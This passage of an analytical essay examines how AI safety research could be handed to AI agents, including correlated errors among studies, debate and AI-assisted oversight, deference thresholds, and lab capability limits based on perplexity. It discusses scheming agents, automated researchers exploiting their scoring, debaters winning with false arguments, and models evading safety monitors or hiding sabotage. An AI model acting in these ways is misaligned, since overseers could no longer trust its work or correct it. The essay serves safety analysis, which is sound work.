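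- Correlation: copies of a model share weights, training data and training methods, so they tend to share mistakes.
- Volume: a safety assessment may rest on far more studies than people could produce, which makes it harder to see how the studies depend on one another. Reviewers may also feel pressure to hurry.
- Arguments people can't follow: a method for aligning a superintelligence might rely on ideas that no human understands.

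The worry about optimisation pressure has the best support so far. Anthropic's agents used unforeseen tricks, and reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues overrated AI-generated ideas. The worry about incomprehensible arguments is still speculative, since Wen and colleagues could follow even the method they called "alien".

The list leaves out another advantage of using AI agents for research, which is that a laboratory can run the same agent a hundred times on the same problem, plant different errors in its material and count how often it detects them. The laboratory can't do that with a human researcher, who remembers the previous attempt.

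These errors would do more damage once agents also design the measures they work towards. For example, a flawed measure of honesty would affect every later study that used it to try to improve honesty.

People could respond by trusting AI research less. A laboratory that gave each AI study a hundredth of the weight of a human one would treat 1,000 AI studies like ten human studies. It would waste a lot of work but wouldn't become overconfident. This seems likely wherever people keep finding bad work, and it is a reason to expect slow progress as well as false confidence. But discounting helps much less with shared errors, because if all 1,000 studies depend on the same mistake, counting them as ten can still greatly overstate the evidence.

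### Ten studies and one assumption

Suppose that, before anyone does a study, there is a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming. A sound study always detects scheming if the agent is scheming, while a misleading one gives a reassuring result either way. Suppose also that every study gives a reassuring result.

If ten studies each have an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose ten studies share one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and are otherwise sound. If the assumption is false, all ten are misleading, so the chance of that is 5%. This is far higher than one in ten billion, even though each study is individually more reliable than the independent ones.

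| Studies, all reassuring | Chance that all are misleading | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| One, with a 10% chance of being misleading | 10% | 2.4% |
| Two independent, 10% each | 1% | 0.25% |
| Ten independent, 10% each | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
| Ten sharing a 5% assumption | 5% | 1.2% |

Two independent studies are better evidence than the ten that share an assumption, or even a thousand like them. Someone who mistook the ten for independent studies would put the chance that all were misleading at 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion, when it is really one in twenty.

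More studies that rely on the same assumption can't get the risk below 5%, the chance that the assumption is false. An experiment that tested the assumption and reduced that chance to 1% would do more for safety than any number of those studies.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume a model's behaviour is best understood as that of a character it learnt during training. People might spot such an explicit assumption, but others are less obvious. Three studies can depend on one another even if no two of them do. Links can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

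The dependence comes partly from the reviewers and partly from the agents. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human and AI errors overlap on questions that overseers might face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. The correlation was 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between those of people and a model. So a human check added more new information than a second AI did, although human and AI errors still overlapped a good deal.

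A developer could avoid combining thousands of studies by having an agent pick the few that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a variation. One agent would write a handful of new studies summarising the whole collection's findings, and a second agent, seeing only these, would try to predict the conclusions of the rest. People would have less to read, and the accuracy of the predictions would show how much the summary had lost. The test would not reveal a false assumption shared by the whole collection, though, because even a perfect summary would repeat it.

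### Training on easier tasks

One remedy is to train AI on tasks that people can grade, and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For instance, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it gets better at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest.

This could work if both tasks depend on understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will become an expert on those tests rather than on honesty. The developer also can't check how well the skill carried over, because it still has no way to mark the harder task.

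Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper while he was the Institute's chief scientist, is sceptical about how well training carries over from one task to another. In June 2026 he told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. His team trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, then trained it to write poetry. Its factual answers remained polite, but it readily wrote racist poems.

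Sparrow was far weaker than current models, and Irving accepts that models may generalise better as they become more capable. He also mentioned a recent OpenAI result in which training on good behaviour in some areas improved behaviour in others. He objects to relying on such generalisation beyond human level, where there is no data yet. A program that trains only against a weak Go player learns moves that beat that player but loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, a model that trains on the approval of people it has surpassed may learn to produce work with flaws they don't notice.

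### AI-assisted oversight

The other remedy is to use AI to help people judge. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human judge only has to settle the point where they disagree. Other methods split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers.

Some of the easier questions will still be fuzzy. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about Agent N+1, however well the AI has isolated that question. Splitting a question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Combining the parts is another problem, because existing methods mostly assume that the conclusion follows logically once each step is right, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. That dependence is the source of the mistake in the example of the ten studies.

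Debate also has a known weakness, which is that a dishonest debater can win with a long, complicated false argument in which neither side can find the flaw. Irving described this happening in experiments at OpenAI, where people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving knows of no good solution. A more basic problem at present is that AI debates become less accurate after a couple of turns.

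Shi and colleagues tested two simpler kinds of help, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Committees of three people without help were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they were often wrong on different questions. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

With one kind of help, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with reasons. With the other, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But people did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, which is where an overseer is needed. On questions Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and on questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

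They also recognised fewer unsafe plans when they had help. They identified 81.2% and 84.9% of the detailed unsafe plans in one set of questions with help, compared with 89.7% without it. Automatic rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer didn't solve the problem either. Across 260 combinations of data and method, the best rules were on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using whichever of the two was more accurate.

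The participants came from an online pool of workers who do AI tasks, and specialists might resist the AI's suggestions better. The comparison was not a strict experiment on the effect of assistance, and each kind of help used only one model. The result is still a reason for caution about measuring AI-assisted oversight by overall accuracy. A laboratory should also report how often people catch the AI's errors with and without help, and it may want reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's.

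Irving and Jacob Pfau, another of the paper's authors, have since helped found Resolution, a non-profit that aims to combine theory with experiments. Its founders see the two as filters for AI research, in which agents would develop a theory, use it to make predictions and then test them. Computers can check proofs, so AI could do much of the theoretical work quickly, while people with good research taste decide which theorems and experiments are worth the effort.

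Adding proofs to the ten studies would help if proofs and experiments failed for different reasons. If a shared assumption gives the experiments a 5% chance of misleading everyone, and a theoretical argument has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that both fail is 1%. But the proofs will be about simplified models of AI, which may contain the same false assumption as the experiments. Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if none of the AIs are scheming.

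### When to hand over everything

Task-by-task delegation can go on for a long time, but most bootstrapping plans end with AI in charge of the research. The plans differ on how good the AI has to be by then.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, includes a "deference argument", in which a developer relies on AI advisors' judgement that other systems are safe. The advisors must be at least as competent and well informed as the people who would otherwise decide, and the developer needs separate reasons to trust them. According to the guide, their competence should be easy to verify by watching them work. That is plausible for competence in machine learning, but it looks optimistic for judgement, because the researchers who marked proposals for TASTE agreed so little with one another.

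The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise sets a higher bar, since the agents have to outperform people at all relevant alignment tasks. The example of the AI that was twice as accurate as the expert suggests that the agents' remaining errors must also be no harder to catch than a person's, or rare enough to make up for being harder to catch.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt recommends a lower bar. A developer that is going to hand over should do so when AI is only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and are easier to oversee. A reasonable target is an AI that can compete with top human experts at safety research, strategy and judgement. It doesn't have to be superhuman at every subtask if its strengths make up for its weaknesses. Before that, people could hand over some tasks completely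 and keep others, such as strategy.

Greenblatt doesn't think it is worth waiting for a faster AI. If people need several months to prepare the handover, it makes little difference whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do.

The lower bar depends on what Greenblatt calls a "Basin of Good Deference". An AI inside it is aligned and sensible enough to make its successors more so, and mistakes shrink from one generation to the next. If the chance of misjudging a generation starts at 2% and halves each time, the chance of getting every generation right never falls below 96%, however many there are. If the chance of misjudgment doubles each time instead, the chance of getting every generation right falls to 18% after six generations. Greenblatt guesses that a good start would give the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over competitors.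 He mostly assumes that scheming has already been ruled out, and would much prefer more time.

The proposals also differ on how much harm poor judgement would do. Greenblatt expects AIs with the judgement of thoughtful safety researchers to be good enough, even though those researchers disagree enormously. Mistakes on difficult questions might make the work several times slower, but experiments would settle many of the disagreements. Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that no experiment reveals. Greenblatt's view is more convincing for ordinary research problems, but theirs is more convincing for the decision to trust the next generation of AIs, because a developer may be unable to test that decision and reverse it.

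Judging an AI against the people it would replace is fairer than holding it to an absolute standard, because people also make mistakes, leak secrets and approve things when tired. If the AI is more capable and more trustworthy than they are, replacing them makes the research safer, even if a lot of risk remains.

A laboratory could also hand over without deciding to. Suppose its agents finish 8,000 half-day tasks a day and it has 50 reviewers who can each check 16 in that time. The reviewers see a tenth of the work. They may still have to approve every deployment, but they probably wouldn't know if something were wrong in the work they hadn't checked.

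### The weakest skill sets the date

People can delegate one task at a time without a general threshold, but a full handover requires one. If AI must be better than people at every relevant task, the handover has to wait until AI is better at the last of these tasks, so the argument from the latest date applies again.

In the earlier illustration with five research skills, the laboratory could delegate coding in January 2030 but would have to wait until January 2033 to hand over everything. If it accepts an AI half a standard deviation below experts at judging safety, as Greenblatt's lower bar might allow, full handover comes only six months earlier, in July 2032. By then the AI is two and a half standard deviations above experts at coding.

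Whether an AI's strengths can make up for a weakness depends on the task. An AI that is mediocre at choosing experiments can compensate by running more of them, because the results show which were worth running. But if it misjudges whether its successor is safe, writing better code won't help, because nothing in the code reveals the mistake. Strengths therefore help mostly with weaknesses whose consequences someone can see in time, and the skills that delay a full handover are those where people can't catch the AI's errors.

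Greenblatt worries that waiting for these skills could be dangerous. By the time AI has enough judgement to take over safety research, it may be extremely superhuman at other things, and it might even be able to seize power before then. Greenblatt therefore recommends training the lagging skills early, especially research on messy conceptual questions, so that a developer can hand safety research over to an AI that is less dangerous in other ways. This is the training that williawa fears would make scheming easier.

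It is uncertain how long the wait will be. Irving expects the fuzzy skills to lag behind the others, but not by years, because AI companies keep collecting data on tasks that are harder and harder to check. That would leave little time between delegating the first tasks and deciding whether to delegate the last. He would like to see a curve of AI progress on tasks without checkable answers, and said he didn't know of a website that had one. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which came out later that summer, supplies part of such a curve. It covers judging arguments, but not combining the evidence of a thousand studies into a decision about the next model.

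## Company policies that still need a threshold

A laboratory can hand research tasks to AI one at a time without declaring that its AI is human-level, but a safety rule needs a clear threshold. If a company promises to add safeguards or stop at a certain point, its staff and the public have to be able to tell when it has reached that point. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to define such points with job titles, a rate of progress and a test score.

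### Interns and researchers

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced two internal goals for OpenAI: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said the company might fail completely to meet them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the researcher as a system that could complete larger research projects by itself.

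These were targets, not safety rules, and Altman's announcement included no test for either. In September 2026, the month of the first deadline, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which no intern could do. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI had an AI intern, because people chose which versions of the problem the agents worked on. An intern often gets a vaguer job, such as finding out why a colleague's experiment gives odd results.

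The hypothetical Model X shows the same problem. Suppose an intern scores 50 on every research task and an expert scores 100. Model X beats the intern at seven of the eight tasks and loses only at judging whether a system is safe, which nobody asks interns to do. So it has arguably passed the intern milestone, even though it trails the expert at five tasks. It also writes code far better than the expert, which the word "intern" doesn't convey.

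A job title covers the tasks that people in that job normally do, so it leaves out dangerous skills such as evading a monitor. A threshold based on a job title can also be met too early or too late, depending on who applies it. A company eager to announce an AI researcher could declare success once its AI did the well-defined tasks, while one that waited until its AI could do the whole job would be held up by the slowest skill, long after the AI had passed experts at the others.

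Anthropic's safety policy once used a job title as a formal threshold. From October 2024, it required stricter safeguards for a model that could either "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company or dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI. In March 2025, Anthropic split these into two separate thresholds.

By February 2026 the first threshold was hard to apply. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than the company liked. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible solution because the report no longer depended on whether a model counted as an entry-level researcher.

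Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, explaining that capability levels set in advance were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). For example, the models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A laboratory trial might have resolved this, but such trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.

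Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and jaggedness widens it. In the earlier illustration with five research skills, people could reasonably disagree for three years about whether AI had reached the level of an expert researcher.

### Twice the rate of progress

The new policy set a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI development. In its February wording, AI would have to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, not doubling the productivity of researchers.

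Doubling researchers' output could be very different from doubling the rate of progress. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' output and computing power, so that it is proportional to the square root of their product. If AI doubles researchers' output and computing power stays the same, progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. AI would have to quadruple their output to double the rate of progress.

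This threshold handles jaggedness much better than a job title does. The speed of progress already reflects how far superb coding makes up for poor research taste, so nobody has to judge that separately. The threshold also applies to the whole workforce of copies, not just to the quality of one copy.

The figure tracks only the skills that speed up AI development, and only as far as someone can measure the results. An AI could become much better at persuading reviewers or hiding sabotage without affecting the figure. The figure also doesn't show whether alignment research is keeping up.

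For some dangers the threshold probably comes too late. An AI that writes nearly all of a laboratory's code has plenty of opportunity to sabotage it, even if slow human work keeps the overall pace of progress from doubling. Claude was already writing almost all of the research code on Leike's side of Anthropic ten months before the company decided it had met the threshold. The threshold could also come too early if AI sped up progress mainly on the kinds of task that dominate benchmarks, while progress on other skills continued at its old pace.

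Anthropic's threshold applies whether the company observes the doubling or expects it. A threshold based only on observation would always be late, because a rate of progress can be measured only after some of the progress has happened. Even with a year of data, the uncertainty range for METR's estimate for Anthropic included values above and below a doubling. If it takes a year to confirm that progress has doubled, two years' worth of progress at the old rate will have happened before any safeguard is due. Using a forecast also leaves time to build the safeguards.

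On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's share-offering filings. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November version, it stated that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

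In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

I think Anthropic was right to include expected progress, but this makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the threshold has been crossed. They can't inspect a company's expectations the way they can rerun a benchmark, and a company that wanted more time could forecast slower progress. An outside auditor with access to the internal evidence would help, and so would a published forecast that people could later compare with the results.

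### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that would apply to every leading laboratory. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman want limits because they think people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned.

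Such limits need a way to measure models. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) had suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that laboratories should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Suppose a model reads a four-word text and, before each word, assigns a probability to every possible next word. It gives the words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/256. Perplexity is the fourth root of 256, because there are four words, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

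Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Lower is better for both. Pachocki would measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and work as an agent, comes later, so it doesn't affect the number.

Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. Pachocki listed four difficulties: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, they don't correspond to particular abilities, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

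Perplexity also has no score that corresponds to human ability. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even a small version of GPT-3. By that standard, AI had been superhuman for years, though it was still far behind people at research. So perplexity can measure the gap between two models, but someone still has to work out what that gap means "relative to people".

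Perplexity is averaged over a whole text, so it can also hide a jump in one skill. Suppose 1% of the test text is about deceiving monitors, and a new model's perplexity on that part falls from 4 to 2 while the rest stays at 4. Overall perplexity falls only from 4 to 3.97, a change that a regulator watching the overall figure would probably miss.

The choice of text matters too. OpenAI used material from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Its published figures therefore measure most directly how well models predict its own code, and coding is one of the skills at which AI passed people early. On this material, the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

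### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

It misses much of what makes models capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

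| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 too early and let through o3, which was more capable. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, which is also a major reason models are jagged.

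Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that time AI learnt to work through long problems and act as an agent, so a limit on perplexity would hardly have detected the arrival of AI that can run experiments. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, so perplexity may be a more useful measure than its history suggests.

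Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he argues that changes to training could make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. The four-word example shows how easy this might be. If the first model gave the last word a probability of one in a million instead of 1/4, its perplexity would rise from 4 to about 89, even though its other predictions hadn't changed.

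The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. An AI trained in a badly designed environment can learn to exploit the scoring, much as Anthropic's automated researchers did. The limit might therefore slow the growth of general ability while making models more uneven in their abilities and harder to trust.

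This last objection is the most serious for a bootstrapping plan, but also the least certain. Companies already have strong reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can, so a limit adds to the pressure only if it leads them to move chips and researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. Kaplan's proposal is closer to Pachocki's than the dispute suggests, since Pachocki also wanted "other measurements". It also suits jagged models better, because it measures one dangerous skill, evading monitors, separately. But it is much coarser than the jaggedness profile that Morris and colleagues proposed.

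### A crude line or none

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, agrees with much of this criticism but still supports a limit on perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone, in which case the limit would come too late to prevent that. They argue that this makes the limit incomplete, not harmful. Once companies had accepted one limit, they could add others and close loopholes as auditors found them. A numerical limit is also harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

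Larsen and colleagues' larger worry is that companies would keep finding better training methods that they weren't allowed to use in full. If the limit were lifted, or one company broke it, progress could be very fast. They still think the delay is worth having unless the later rush does more harm than the extra time does good, and they would prefer to restrict the build-up of unused methods as well.

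Some thresholds are too crude to help. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Faisal, Kaplan repeated a disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. A perplexity threshold should work better than a limit on computing power, because perplexity falls when training becomes more efficient, even if the company uses no more chips.

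Anthropic's experience is some evidence that an ambiguous threshold can still be useful. When the company couldn't tell whether its models had passed a threshold they were approaching, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It credits the policy with making it build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The thresholds were much less useful for persuading others that the models had become dangerous, since a company that isn't sure its model has passed a threshold can't easily convince a government that it has.

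Caution is reasonable when a missing safeguard would do much more harm than an unnecessary one. If it would do a hundred times as much, a company should act as soon as it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that it has crossed the threshold. Waiting for proof makes sense only if the safeguard would do nearly as much harm as the danger.

A jagged model seems to call for several thresholds, with a response as soon as it crosses any of them, but this rule would cause many false alarms. If five tests each have an independent 10% chance of going off by mistake, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. A company that had to stop all training each time would soon want to abandon the rule. It could instead set a different response for each threshold. For example, it might restrict what the model may do inside the company if the model scores high on evading monitors, and delay the next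 training run if overall progress speeds up.
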